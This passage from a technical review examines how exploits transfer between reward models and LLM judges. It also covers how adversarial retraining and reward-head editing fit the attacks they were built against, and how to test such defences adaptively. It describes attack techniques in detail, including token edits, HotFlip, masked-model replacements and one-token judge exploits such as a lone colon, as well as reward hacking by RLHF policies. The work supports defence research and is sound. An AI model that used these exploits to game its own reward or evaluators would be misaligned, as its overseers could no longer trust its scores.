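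*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar pattern when LLM judges compared the pairs in RewardBench. The errors of leading judges from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, close to the 0.40 between different Gemini models. Choosing judges from different companies therefore did little to make their errors independent. Errors were much less correlated among the weaker open-weight judges.

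The paper doesn't identify the cause, but wrong labels in the benchmark may be part of it. Suppose that 5% of the labels are wrong and that two judges' real mistakes are independent. If each judge misjudges 25% of pairs, their measured errors will have a correlation of only 0.06. If each misjudges 5%, the correlation will be 0.45, because many of their apparent errors are correct verdicts that both judges gave on mislabelled pairs.

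Forecasting studies have a related problem, because a surprising event can make every forecaster wrong at once. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), errors by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, but such events may explain part of that correlation.

Replaying an attack on other judges gives more direct evidence of whether it transfers, and correlations on ordinary responses can't replace this test. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, an attack trained against the judge Command R+ also earned the highest scores from three other judges. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* recommends measuring how errors vary together on responses that the optimised policy can produce, rather than assuming that models with different names or developers fail independently.

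### Explanations from image classifiers

Researchers studied transfer in image classifiers years before they attacked reward models. An adversarial example is an image changed slightly to make a classifier mislabel it, and many such images also fool other classifiers.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, attribute the transfer of adversarial examples between classifiers to patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it predicts the correct label on average, and robust if it still does so after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to the image. Some features are useful but not robust. For example, a faint texture might predict "cat" in natural photographs, but an attacker could add it to a picture of a dog. Classifiers trained on similar data tend to learn the same non-robust features, so one altered image can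 fool several of them.

Ilyas and colleagues made small changes to images until a classifier put them in the wrong class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled. When the wrong classes were chosen at random, a classifier trained on this set correctly classified 63.3% of unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. The small changes must therefore have contained patterns that also predict the labels of unaltered images.

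Ilyas and colleagues also trained five types of network on images altered to fool one particular classifier. The types that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original classifier's adversarial examples. This supports the idea that shared features cause transfer. But they also cite adversarial examples that Nakkiran designed not to transfer, from which a new classifier learned nothing useful. These resemble the private errors in the simple model.

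Length is a plausible fragile feature for reward models, since it weakly predicts which summary people prefer and stops predicting it once a policy exploits it. A direct test would be to label one reward model's exploits as preferred, train a new reward model on them, and check its accuracy on ordinary pairs. None of the reward-model studies described so far ran this test. Fragile features may also be hard to remove. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that fragile features in image classifiers rely on the same underlying patterns as robust ones.

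Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer through gradients. An input's gradient gives the direction of change that raises a classifier's loss fastest. If an attacker takes a small step of length ε along the source model's gradient, the target model's loss rises by about

ε · ‖g_target‖ · cos θ

where ‖g_target‖ is the length of the target's gradient and θ is the angle between the two gradients. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by ε · ‖g_target‖, so the transferred attack achieves a fraction cos θ of that. If the gradients point the same way, nothing is lost, and if they are at right angles, the attack has no effect.

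This agrees with the model of shared and private errors. If each gradient is the sum of a shared part with squared length 1 and a private part with squared length 3, and all these parts are at right angles to one another, the cosine between two gradients is 1/4, the same fraction as before.

Demontis and colleagues identify two other influences on transfer. Targets with larger gradients are easier to attack from any source. Simpler source models also tend to produce attacks that transfer better, because a complex model's loss has many local peaks that shift when its training data change. An attack that reaches one of these peaks may not raise another model's loss. They confirmed the theory on handwritten digits, malware and faces, with classifiers ranging from logistic regression to neural networks.

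The formula based on the angle between two models' gradients is difficult to apply to reward models. It holds for small changes to the input, but many exploits rewrite the whole response. Reward models built on different base models also have different vocabularies and embeddings, so the angle between their gradients usually isn't defined. Researchers could instead make the same edits to the same responses and check whether the two models' scores change together.

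Tiwari and colleagues measured the size of the high-scoring region around each adversarial string in process reward models. The Qwen model had the largest regions, but its strings had failed on new problems, so a large region was not enough for strings to transfer between problems.

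## How defences come to fit the exploits they were built against

Once researchers have found exploits for a reward model, developers can use them to repair it. Most add the exploits to the training data as rejected responses. Others edit the trained model so it stops rewarding whatever the exploits have in common. The repaired model does better on tests made from similar exploits, but it may keep most of its other mistakes.

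A repair can fit the particular exploits that developers stored, the kind of attack that produced them, or the categories of a benchmark. Detecting each of these problems requires a different test.

| What the repair fits | Result that looks like robustness | Test that could expose the problem |
|---|---|---|
| The stored exploits | They stop working when replayed | The same attack, run again on the repaired model |
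| One kind of attack | That attack fails on new prompts | A different kind of attack |
| A benchmark's categories | Higher accuracy on new items in those categories | Flaws from outside the categories, or a fresh search |

### Retraining on Adv-RM's exploits

Bukharin and colleagues used Adv-RM's exploits to train more robust reward models. They built the new training pairs without hand labelling, using an exploit as the rejected response and an ordinary response from the attacker's starting model as the chosen one. The ordinary response had to score above that model's average for the prompt, so that the reward model would not learn to prefer poor answers.

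The researchers added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original preference data and trained a new reward model from scratch. They then attacked the new model, added the exploits they found and trained another one. After two rounds Adv-RM no longer succeeded. The whole procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF.

In the synthetic experiments, policies did best when their reward model had trained on about 1,000 exploits, and worse when it had trained on more. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the exploits are too similar, so training on many of them makes the reward model overfit. For example, if a thousand bad answers all lack punctuation, a reward model can lower its loss by penalising missing punctuation, and another thousand would only strengthen that rule. Wrong labels are a less likely cause, since the gold judgement in these experiments confirmed nearly all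 of the attack's successes. The researchers did not compare similar exploits with varied ones, which would test their explanation directly.

### Why other attacks may still work

The result after two rounds is better evidence than a replay of stored exploits, because Bukharin and colleagues ran a new search on each retrained model, though always with the same method, Adv-RM. Suppose a reward model has ten weaknesses and Adv-RM can find three of them. Retraining that removes those three would cut Adv-RM's success rate to zero but leave the other seven in place. Any mistakes that Adv-RM's two reward models share would be among those seven, because the attack can't find them.

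Adv-RM's attacker would also hardly ever generate the thousands of misspelled words and odd replacements that an editing attack tries. Tamber and colleagues point out that Bukharin and colleagues did not test their retrained models against standard attacks of this sort.

### Training against one kind of edit

Tamber and colleagues trained reward models against one kind of attack and then tested them on several. Their method relies on the assumption that a random edit doesn't make a response better, so the edited version should not outscore the original. For each response y in the training data, they made an edited copy y′ and added a penalty to the usual loss:

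w · max(0, r(x, y′) − r(x, y))²

This is a squared hinge penalty. It is zero when the edited copy scores no higher than the original, and it grows with the square of any increase. An increase of 0.2 gives a penalty of 0.04·w and an increase of 0.4 gives 0.16·w, where w sets the strength of the training.

The researchers applied this penalty separately to character and word changes, to HotFlip's gradient-guided token swaps and to inserted sentences. They also tried two methods with other losses. PGD (projected gradient descent) training shifts the tokens' embeddings slightly in a direction that raises the loss and trains the model on both the original and shifted versions. Paraphrase training penalises any difference between the scores of a response and its paraphrase. The combined training used all of these methods except paraphrase training.

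The table gives the success rate of each attack on reward models built from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and trained at medium strength. The numbers in brackets are the average number of edits needed, counting each failed attack as 512 edits.

| Training | Character and word changes | HotFlip | Masked language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.3% (98) | 95.3% (94) | 99.3% (49) | 2.33% |
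| Character and word changes | 67.0% (256) | 88.0% (176) | 96.0% (71) | 1.79% |
| HotFlip | 73.7% (226) | 68.3% (258) | 97.0% (76) | 2.04% |
| PGD | 89.0% (148) | 92.7% (123) | 98.0% (66) | 1.99% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 92.0% (142) | 97.7% (74) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 94.0% (118) | 98.7% (61) | 2.23% |
| Combined | 62.7% (276) | 64.7% (272) | 97.0% (83) | 0.03% |

Training against HotFlip lowered HotFlip's success rate by 27 percentage points. Some of the protection carried over to character and word changes, whose success rate fell by almost 20 points. But attacks using the masked language model still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%, a difference of 7 of the 300 attacked responses.

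A plausible reason is that HotFlip and random spelling changes both produce broken text, so a reward model that learns to give one lower scores also gives the other lower scores. The masked language model's replacements are much more readable, and some may deserve a higher score.

Stronger training helped more. With w 32 times as large, HotFlip training cut the success rate of HotFlip attacks to 42.0% and of character and word changes to 30.3%, but attacks using the masked language model still succeeded 89.7% of the time.

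These results also give mixed support for combining methods. At medium strength, combined training gave the lowest success rates for character changes and HotFlip, and all three editing attacks needed the most edits against it. But the stronger HotFlip training did better than combined training on all three. Tamber and colleagues report attack results for the combined reward model only at medium strength, so it's unclear how it would compare at high strength. Combined training has a clearer advantage against inserted sentences, which raised the score 0.03% of the time after combined training and 1.04% of the time after the stronger HotFlip training.

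How well the protection carries over also depends on the type of model. Training on inserted sentences made reward models harder to attack with all three kinds of edit, but it made all three slightly more successful against rerankers, which sort search results by relevance. PGD had mixed effects even on reward models. At low and high strength, it raised the success rate of sentence-insertion attacks from 2.33% to about 4%.

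### What a high success rate leaves out

Tamber and colleagues warn that the high success rates don't show that adversarial training failed. They gave their search up to 512 steps so that they could compare how many edits each model withstood. By that measure, HotFlip training helped against the masked language model attack, which needed an average of 76 edits instead of 49.

A failed attack counts as 512 edits, so a few more failures can raise the average a lot. Among successful attacks alone, the masked language model's took an average of about 45 edits on the original reward model and 63 on the HotFlip-trained one, while HotFlip's took about 73 and 140. The training therefore made successful attacks longer as well as less common.

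The penalty itself may explain why long searches still succeed. In training, each edited copy is only one step away from the original, while an attack can chain hundreds of steps. If every edit raises the score by 0.05, the penalty for one edit is almost nothing (0.0025·w), but sixty edits raise the score by 3 points.

A tester who stops an attack early can make a defence look much stronger than it is. When Tamber and colleagues attacked a search-engine model, their smaller search succeeded 72.2% of the time without adversarial training and 9.3% of the time after strong training against character and word changes. Their full search succeeded 99.7% of the time without that training and 78.0% of the time with it.

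### Paraphrases and empty answers

Wu and colleagues introduced paraphrase training in reWordBench. They trained a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores and found that it was also more robust to the other transformations in their benchmark. On one difficult part of RewardBench, the training roughly halved the loss of accuracy caused by the transformations.

The same idea, paraphrase training, did little against Tamber and colleagues' attacks. At medium strength, none of the success rates fell by more than about 1.3 points, and increasing the training strength had almost no consistent effect on the number of edits needed. Yet it gave the lowest loss on ordinary validation data of all the methods, so a developer who chose a defence by that measure would have picked the one that protected least.

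The two findings are compatible because reWordBench doesn't search for the worst case on a given reward model. Paraphrases are also fluent text that a language model wrote, so training a reward model to treat a text and its paraphrase alike gives it few examples of the strange text an attack can produce.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao et al., 2025) shows that many LLM judges that check an answer against a reference solution accept a lone colon, or an opening such as "Thought process:", as a correct answer. Zhao and colleagues cut model outputs short, labelled the fragments as wrong and trained judges on them. The resulting judges accepted these empty answers far less often. But the training fragments closely resemble the exploits in the test, so the result is little evidence of robustness to fluent answers that reach the wrong conclusion.

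### HARVE: removing a direction from the reward head

Liu and colleagues repaired reward models without retraining them. Their method, HARVE, changes only the reward head, the final linear layer that produces the score. The rest of the network turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers h, and the head multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

For each of the eight reward models, they targeted its three or four weakest professional patterns in RewardHackBench's training pairs. Within each pattern, they kept only the pairs in which the flawed response had outscored the good one. They subtracted the good response's h from the flawed response's h and averaged the differences. The average, d, is a direction in the network's internal space from good responses to flawed ones that the model overrates.

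HARVE then removes the part of w that points along these directions. With a single direction, and v as d scaled to length 1, the new weights are

w_new = w − α · (w · v) · v

When there are several directions, which may overlap, HARVE finds a set of perpendicular directions that spans them, then subtracts the part of w along each. α sets the strength of the edit. At α = 1, the original directions have no effect on the head's output.

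For the pairs used to compute d, the edit changes the average score gap between flawed and good responses in a predictable way:

w_new · d = (1 − α) · (w · d)

Suppose the flawed responses scored 2 points higher than the good ones on average before the edit. At α = 1 the average gap is 0, and at α = 1.25 the good responses lead by 0.5. Liu and colleagues chose α separately for each model, with values from 1.10 to 2.50. Because every value was above 1, all eight edited heads penalise features they used to reward. The formula guarantees an average improvement on the pairs used for the edit, so testing whether the edit generalises requires other pairs.

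### What HARVE's gains measure

Liu and colleagues tested the edited models on new pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model preferred the good response.

| Reward model | Targeted patterns, before and after | Other patterns, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | 53.2 → 85.5 | 73.1 → 77.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 58.9 → 78.9 | 74.2 → 75.4 |
| GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | 46.5 → 82.9 | 84.8 → 84.4 |
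| Skywork-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 75.1 → 92.4 | 85.5 → 86.5 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 67.9 → 90.3 | 72.3 → 76.5 |
| FsfairX-LLaMA3-8B | 57.5 → 87.0 | 75.7 → 76.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 65.9 → 84.4 | 91.2 → 89.6 |
| InternLM2-20B | 73.2 → 88.4 | 82.8 → 80.9 |

In the paper's results, the plain average gain is 24.0 points on the targeted patterns and 1.0 point on the others. The text instead gives 21.1 points for the targeted patterns. It also says that all eight models improved on the other patterns, although three got slightly worse.

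The gain on targeted patterns is large, even though Liu and colleagues estimated each direction from only about nine pairs on average, and some from three. The gain extends to new pairs of the same pattern, so the edit captured something those pairs share with the training examples. But GPT-5-mini wrote the flawed responses in both the training and test pairs, following the same descriptions of the flaws. The test therefore doesn't show how the edited models would handle flaws such as an invented court case or a missing caveat in another author's responses.

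The edit helped on some of the general patterns from LLMBar, even though Liu and colleagues never used those patterns to compute a direction. On the two off-topic patterns, accuracy rose by an average of 5.7 points, mostly because two weak models improved a lot. Accuracy fell by 1.1 points on the three patterns in which polished writing hides an error.

Liu and colleagues also tested the models on the hard part of RM-Bench, another benchmark of response pairs. The average score rose for seven of the eight models, and RM-Mistral gained more than 20 points. But they considered RM-Bench results when they chose α, so this isn't a fully independent test. The average also doesn't show losses in individual categories. GRM's score rose from 31.8% to 64.3% on chat but fell from 36.2% to 28.9% on mathematics.

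HARVE beat fine-tuning on the targeted patterns for every model, but the comparison somewhat favours HARVE. Fine-tuning used pairs from all eight professional patterns, while HARVE concentrated on each model's worst ones. The fine-tuned models also kept their original reward heads, the only part that HARVE changes.

The paper includes no new search for exploits on the edited models and acknowledges that they were not used in RLHF. A new search could start with the directions that the edit reversed. If a head once rewarded responses for dropping caveats and now penalises them for it, an attacker might raise the score by adding needless caveats, a pattern that HARVE did not target.

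### Choosing corrections without the benchmark's answers

One way to reduce the dependence on a benchmark's categories is to decide what to correct without using its labels. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) start from a list of attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with the user). Using ordinary preference data, they learn how each attribute appears inside the reward model and prepare an edit to the reward head that reduces its influence. They make each edit as strong as they can without losing more than a fixed amount of accuracy on separate validation pairs.

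For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly the scores vary with each one and again by how much each one's edit would change the scores, then adds the two ranks. If length ranks first and second (a total of 3) and confidence ranks third and first (a total of 4), the length edit gets priority. This step uses the dataset's responses and scores but doesn't require labels showing which response in each pair is better.

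Across five reward models, the version of BiasReducer that combines several edits raised accuracy on three benchmarks about superficial preferences by averages of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. The largest gain came on pairs that set style against human preference, but some models still did poorly on those pairs. Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, for example, improved from 22.9% to 39.7%, still below the 50% expected from guessing.

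A reward that rises with confidence isn't always biased, because confident answers in a dataset may also be more accurate. BiasReducer can't distinguish a bias toward confidence from a preference for accuracy using responses and scores alone. The three benchmarks favour it here because they focus on cases where superficial attributes mislead a reward model. BiasReducer's list of attributes is also fixed in advance, so it has no edit for an exploit unlike anything on the list.

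RewardExplainer can look for biases beyond a fixed list. After He and colleagues identified biases in a reward model's preferences, they had a language model add each one to rejected responses while leaving the chosen responses unchanged. They removed any rewrite that was now as good as the chosen response, then fine-tuned the reward model on the remaining pairs. They report less reward hacking on benchmarks and little loss of general ability. RewardHackBench is a harder test for this method than for HARVE, because the training targets came from the reward model's behaviour, not the benchmark's patterns.

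### The case for removing known exploits

Defenders have good reasons to fix the exploits they know about, even if others remain. Anyone can copy a published exploit without running a search, and some exploits work on many reward models. A policy in training may also find the simplest ones on its own.

The repairs also reduced ordinary accuracy little, if at all, in these studies. Bukharin and colleagues' retrained model scored 84.0% on RewardBench, compared with 83.3% for the conventional one. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments at medium strength, every kind of adversarial training lowered the loss on ordinary validation pairs, and average benchmark accuracy stayed within 0.6 points of the original.

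Adversarial training can also give some protection against attacks it did not include. When Tamber and colleagues increased the strength of HotFlip training, attacks by the masked language model tended to need more edits (rank correlation 0.72). A policy in RLHF samples only a limited number of responses, so it may be less likely to find exploits that take more changes to reach. This benefit is uncertain because a policy learns to produce whole responses rather than edit them one word at a time.

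Once developers have trained a model on a benchmark's patterns, a higher score on that benchmark confirms that the repair worked on those patterns, but it is no longer a fair estimate of how the model handles others. Estimating that requires attacks that played no part in the repair. For Tamber and colleagues' HotFlip-trained model, the masked language model's 97.0% is therefore a better guide to the remaining weakness than HotFlip's 68.3%.

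## What adversarial machine learning learned about adaptive evaluation

Researchers who defend image classifiers ran into the same problem years earlier. A defence would stop every attack tested in its own paper and then fail against a new one. Between 2018 and 2020, several teams attacked published defences again and worked out why the original tests had missed the weaknesses. Most of the reasons also apply to reward models, although some of the methods rely on a limit that doesn't exist for text.

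These studies usually report a classifier's accuracy on adversarial examples, so lower accuracy means a more successful attack. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's parameters and can calculate its gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs.

### Defences that hid their gradients

The standard attack changes an image in small steps along the gradient of the classifier's loss. A defence can stop this attack by leaving it no useful gradient. Researchers call this gradient masking. Images that fool the classifier still exist, but this attack can't find them.

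In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine had been presented as able to withstand white-box attackers. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of these completely and one partly.

One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A brightness of 0.67 gives the same row, so a tiny change usually has no effect and the gradient is zero. The defence's developers combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy under their own white-box attack. But images altered to fool a different classifier lowered the accuracy to 67%. A white-box attacker could have used those images too, so the 80% must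 have been too high.

Athalye and colleagues used the encoding to compute the classifier's output, but a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%. An adversarially trained classifier without the encoding kept about 50%, so the encoding had made the defence worse. The encoding had also weakened the attack that generated the training images, so the classifier had only learned to resist a weak attack.

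Athalye and colleagues compare the final adaptive attack to a test set, which developers should use only after they have finished building the model. If the developers then change the defence, the old result no longer counts and they need a new attack.

### Why existing attacks are a poor test

A year later, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) drew guidelines from such failures. Existing attacks were designed and tuned for earlier defences, so they may fail against a new defence even if it isn't robust. Carlini and colleagues call resistance to non-adaptive attacks "necessary but not sufficient" and consider testing for it to be of very limited use. They also warn against testing a defence only with the attack used to train it. The same problem arises when developers retrain a reward model on Adv-RM's exploits and then test it with Adv-RM.

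Some researchers in adversarial machine learning recommend adaptive attacks even where nobody intends to attack the system. Suppose a system fails on one in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a search aimed at failures may find it. The same reasoning applies to reward models, because a policy in training searches for high scores without intending to attack anything.

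The guidelines include a long checklist but warn against following it mechanically. According to them, a useless defence could pass every item, and they name a strong defence that doesn't.

### Adaptive tests that were too weak

According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of new defences that came with an adaptive test rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen recent defences, almost all of which had reported adaptive tests, and lowered the accuracy of every one. They contacted the developers of all thirteen, and the developers of twelve confirmed the results.

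The original testers had often reused an attack that broke some earlier defence, or given their attack an objective that didn't match what counted as success. One defence, for example, has a base classifier that names a class and a separate detector for each class. It accepts an image only if the detector for the named class scores the image highly. To get a picture of a dog accepted as a cat, an attacker has to fool both the base classifier and the cat detector.

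The developers' attack first fooled the base classifier and then raised the highest score among all the detectors for wrong classes. It could therefore raise the truck detector's score while the base classifier was answering "cat", which doesn't help the attack succeed. Tramèr and colleagues chose one wrong class at a time, pushed the base classifier towards it and then raised the score of that class's detector. With the defence set to reject 5% of ordinary images by mistake, this change lowered its accuracy under attack from 30% to 11%.

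A good attack objective rises only when the attack gets closer to success. A reward model's score is not a good objective by itself, because Bukharin and colleagues' over-trained policy often raised the score by writing good answers.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that their successful attacks were simpler than the ones in the original papers. One team had tested its own defence with an attack that added together four loss terms, and the attack mostly failed. A simpler search reduced that defence's accuracy on one set of images to 0%. It is easier to tell why an attack isn't working when it has fewer parts.

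### AutoAttack, a standard set of searches

Tailored attacks take expertise, and two teams may attack the same defence with very different skill. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) offers a standard alternative called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks with fixed settings. Three use gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs only the classifier's scores. AutoAttack counts an image as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds on it.

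The table shows their results for two defences. One is Madry and colleagues' well-known version of adversarial training. The other, k-Winners Take All, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network, which destroys useful gradients.

| Attack | Adversarial training | k-Winners Take All |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 79.3% |
| Gradient steps, usual loss | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Gradient steps, alternative loss | 44.3% | 32.3% |
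| FAB (gradients, smallest change) | 44.8% | 79.3% |
| Square Attack (no gradients) | 53.1% | 20.4% |
| Worst result per image | 44.0% | 18.5% |
| Accuracy in the original paper | 47.0% | 52.4% |

The three gradient attacks get similar results against adversarial training, and the random search does worse, as expected from an attack with less information. Against k-Winners Take All, the random search does best and FAB fails completely, so a tester who had used only FAB would have concluded that the defence was perfect.

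AutoAttack lowered accuracy below the figure in the original paper for all but one of 49 models without random components, and by more than 10 points for 13 of them. Croce and Hein nonetheless propose it as a minimal test, not the ultimate attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke four defences that Croce and Hein also tested, including two that AutoAttack broke only in part. They add that AutoAttack would need changes to work on many other defences, such as those that can reject an image.

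Researchers still use AutoAttack widely. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes its popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that each search has finished and its mix of attacks. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a public leaderboard of more than 120 defended models. The leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known estimate, so results from a stronger attack can correct the AutoAttack figure.

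AutoAttack falls between a fixed exploit set and a tailored attack, because it runs the same algorithms on every model but searches for new adversarial inputs each time. A tailored attack can also change the algorithm.

### The same lesson for language models

Similar failures have since appeared in defences for language models. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 such defences with adaptive attacks in *The Attacker Moves Second*, although most had near-zero attack success rates in their original evaluations. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* that many defences that did well on a fixed test set failed after small changes to the attack. For the same reason, *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) warns developers against choosing a defence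 by its results on a static benchmark.

The pattern extends to privacy. *Tokenizer Tokens Tell Training Tales* (2026) tests defences against attackers who try to work out which data a developer used for training. Removing revealing tokens held a naive attacker to a score of 0.548, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An attacker who knew about the removal reached 0.694 by looking for the traces it left.

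### What changes when the target is a reward model

Image researchers usually allow the attacker to change an image x only into an image x′ for which

D(x, x′) ≤ ε

where D measures the difference between the images and ε is small. A change this small shouldn't turn a dog into a cat, so the correct label stays the same and nobody has to look at the altered image.

Attacks on reward models have no such limit, because a policy can write any response. A single word can turn a wrong answer into a right one, so each suspected exploit needs a gold judgement. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty for attacks on language models in general, where success has become partly subjective and researchers often rely on LLM judges that make mistakes and that attackers can fool.

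Errors by the judge become more serious as the search gets larger. Suppose a reward model has no exploits at all, and a judge wrongly confirms 3% of the candidates it sees, with independent mistakes. With one candidate per prompt, the measured success rate is 3%. With 20 candidates per prompt, counting the worst result, it is

1 − 0.97²⁰ ≈ 46%

If a second, independent judge with the same error rate must also agree, the figure falls to 1.8%. LLM judges often make the same mistakes as each other, so human annotators are safer for the second check.

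The opposite error is also possible. Rando and colleagues note that a defence can score almost perfectly if it resembles the judge that evaluates it. If developers use the same LLM judge to label exploits for training and to confirm exploits in the test, the repaired reward model may learn the judge's mistakes. The test would then count responses that fool both as failed attacks.

Another check from image research needs adjusting for reward models. Carlini and colleagues expect an attack to succeed every time if it can change the image without limit, because it could replace a picture of a dog with one of a real cat. The equivalent attack on a reward model could replace a bad answer with a good one, which raises the score but isn't an exploit. Testers can still use the check to confirm that their search can raise scores, provided they measure success by the reward model's score alone and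 not by the gold judgement.

Gradients are also less useful for text than for images. In Tamber and colleagues' experiments, gradient-free edits from a masked language model succeeded more often than HotFlip's gradient-guided edits. This would suggest gradient masking in an image classifier, but in a reward model it may only mean that gradients are a poor guide to which word to replace.

Reward models are easier to attack than chat models in one respect. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that automated attacks on language models typically fall well short of complete success even against undefended models, and that human attackers still do better. To automate an attack on a chat model, the attacker has to find a measurable stand-in for "harmful answer". A reward model outputs a number that an automated search can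 raise directly, so the attacker needs a stand-in only for low quality.

### A procedure for testing a reward model

Adapted to reward models, the lessons give a procedure with seven steps.

1. Freeze the defended model. The developers finish all training and editing, settle how the model combines step scores or the scores of several networks, and save that exact version. If they change anything afterwards, the test starts again.

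2. Search the frozen version anew. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate still rises. A flat result can still mislead, as TOMPA's slow start shows. Testers should therefore also run the search on a reward model with a known weakness. If it fails there too, the fault lies with the search.

3. Fit the objective to the way the model computes its score. A search that works on a model that uses the last step's score may stall on one that uses the lowest, which probably contributed to the failed gradient attack on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B.

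4. Run several different attacks and count the worst result for each prompt. Two versions of nearly the same attack add little.

5. Include transferred exploits as one of the attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend a source model as similar as possible to the defended one, such as the same model without its defence, and examples that fool several source models at once.

6. Keep one family of attacks out of the defence's training. The families have to differ in kind. HotFlip and random spelling changes would be a poor choice, because training against one gave some protection against the other.

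7. Check that stronger access never does worse. An attacker who has the parameters can also run every attack that needs only scores, so the success rate for full access has to include those attacks. If the gradient attack alone does worse than a score-only attack, testers should look for a fault in it before they report a result.

For the third step, testers can replace the minimum with a smooth version when they calculate gradients:

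−(1/k) · log( Σᵢ e^(−k·sᵢ) )

Here sᵢ is the score of step i, and a larger k brings the result closer to the true minimum. For step scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.4 and k = 10, the smooth version gives 0.27 instead of 0.3. Its gradient puts 73% of the weight on the second step and 27% on the third, so the search can improve both weak steps at once. Testers still use the true minimum to decide whether the finished response is an exploit.

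The fourth step corresponds to this formula:

success rate = (1/N) · Σₓ maxₐ sₐ(x)

N is the number of prompts, and sₐ(x) is 1 if attack a produces a confirmed exploit for prompt x and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 prompts, and both succeed on 15 of them. Either attack alone gives a success rate of 40%, but an exploit exists for at least 65 of the prompts.

Testers also need to report the reward model's accuracy on ordinary pairs. If a model gave every response the same score, every attack on it would fail because it would never rank a bad response above a good one, but it would be useless for training.

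### Two reward models that swap places

An invented example shows how much the choice of test matters. A tester has 100 prompts and two frozen reward models, A and B. The tester runs the same search against each model and gets one response per prompt, and human annotators check every apparent success. The tester then tries the 100 responses found against each model on the other model.

| Test | Success on A | Success on B | Model that looks stronger |
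|---|---|---|---|
| Responses found on A | 60% | 10% | B |
| Responses found on B | 12% | 75% | A |
| Both sets together | 36% | 42.5% | A |
| Each model's own search | 60% | 75% | A |
| Worst result per prompt | 64% | 78% | A |

A and B each do badly on the responses found by searching against them, so a published benchmark that contains only one model's set makes the other model look far stronger. The two resulting rankings mainly reflect which model the search targeted.

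Mixing the sets doesn't solve the problem, because the ranking then depends on the mixture. If A's responses make up a share w of the benchmark, the success rates are

on A: 60w + 12(1 − w) = 12 + 48w

on B: 10w + 75(1 − w) = 75 − 65w

The two are equal when w is about 0.56. Above that share B looks stronger, and below it A does.

The fourth row compares the models on equal terms, since it uses a separate search against each. The last row adds the transferred responses. Of the 12 that work on A, 4 are for prompts on which the search against A had failed, so A's total rises to 64%. Of the 10 that work on B, 3 are for prompts on which the search against B had failed, which brings B's total to 78%. Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison over statements that one defence is stronger against one attack and weaker against another.

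Running the same search on both models can still give an unfair comparison. Suppose A combines its step scores in a way that slows the search. If the search ran for twice as many steps, it might reach 80% on A and 76% on B. With 100 prompts, a 4-point gap could easily be due to chance, so A's apparent advantage would be gone. Testers should compare models only after the search has stopped improving on each of them.

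### Results depend on the attacker

A low success rate in an adaptive test may reflect a weak attacker. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers knew their own systems well and, in most cases, had tried to attack them. Human testing has the same limitation. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail, regularly misses failures before release.

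This objection limits what a failed attack can prove, but not what a successful one can. Other teams can check a failed attack if the developers publish the model and the attack's settings. Such checks were rare when Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines. They counted about one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten proposing new ones. Missing code was part of the reason, since Athalye and colleagues had spent five times as long rebuilding defences as evaluating them.

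Tramèr and colleagues argue that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because for any given attack someone could build a weak defence that stops it. For example, a reward model could give its lowest score to any text made mostly of non-words. This would defeat TOMPA, but every fluent exploit would still work.

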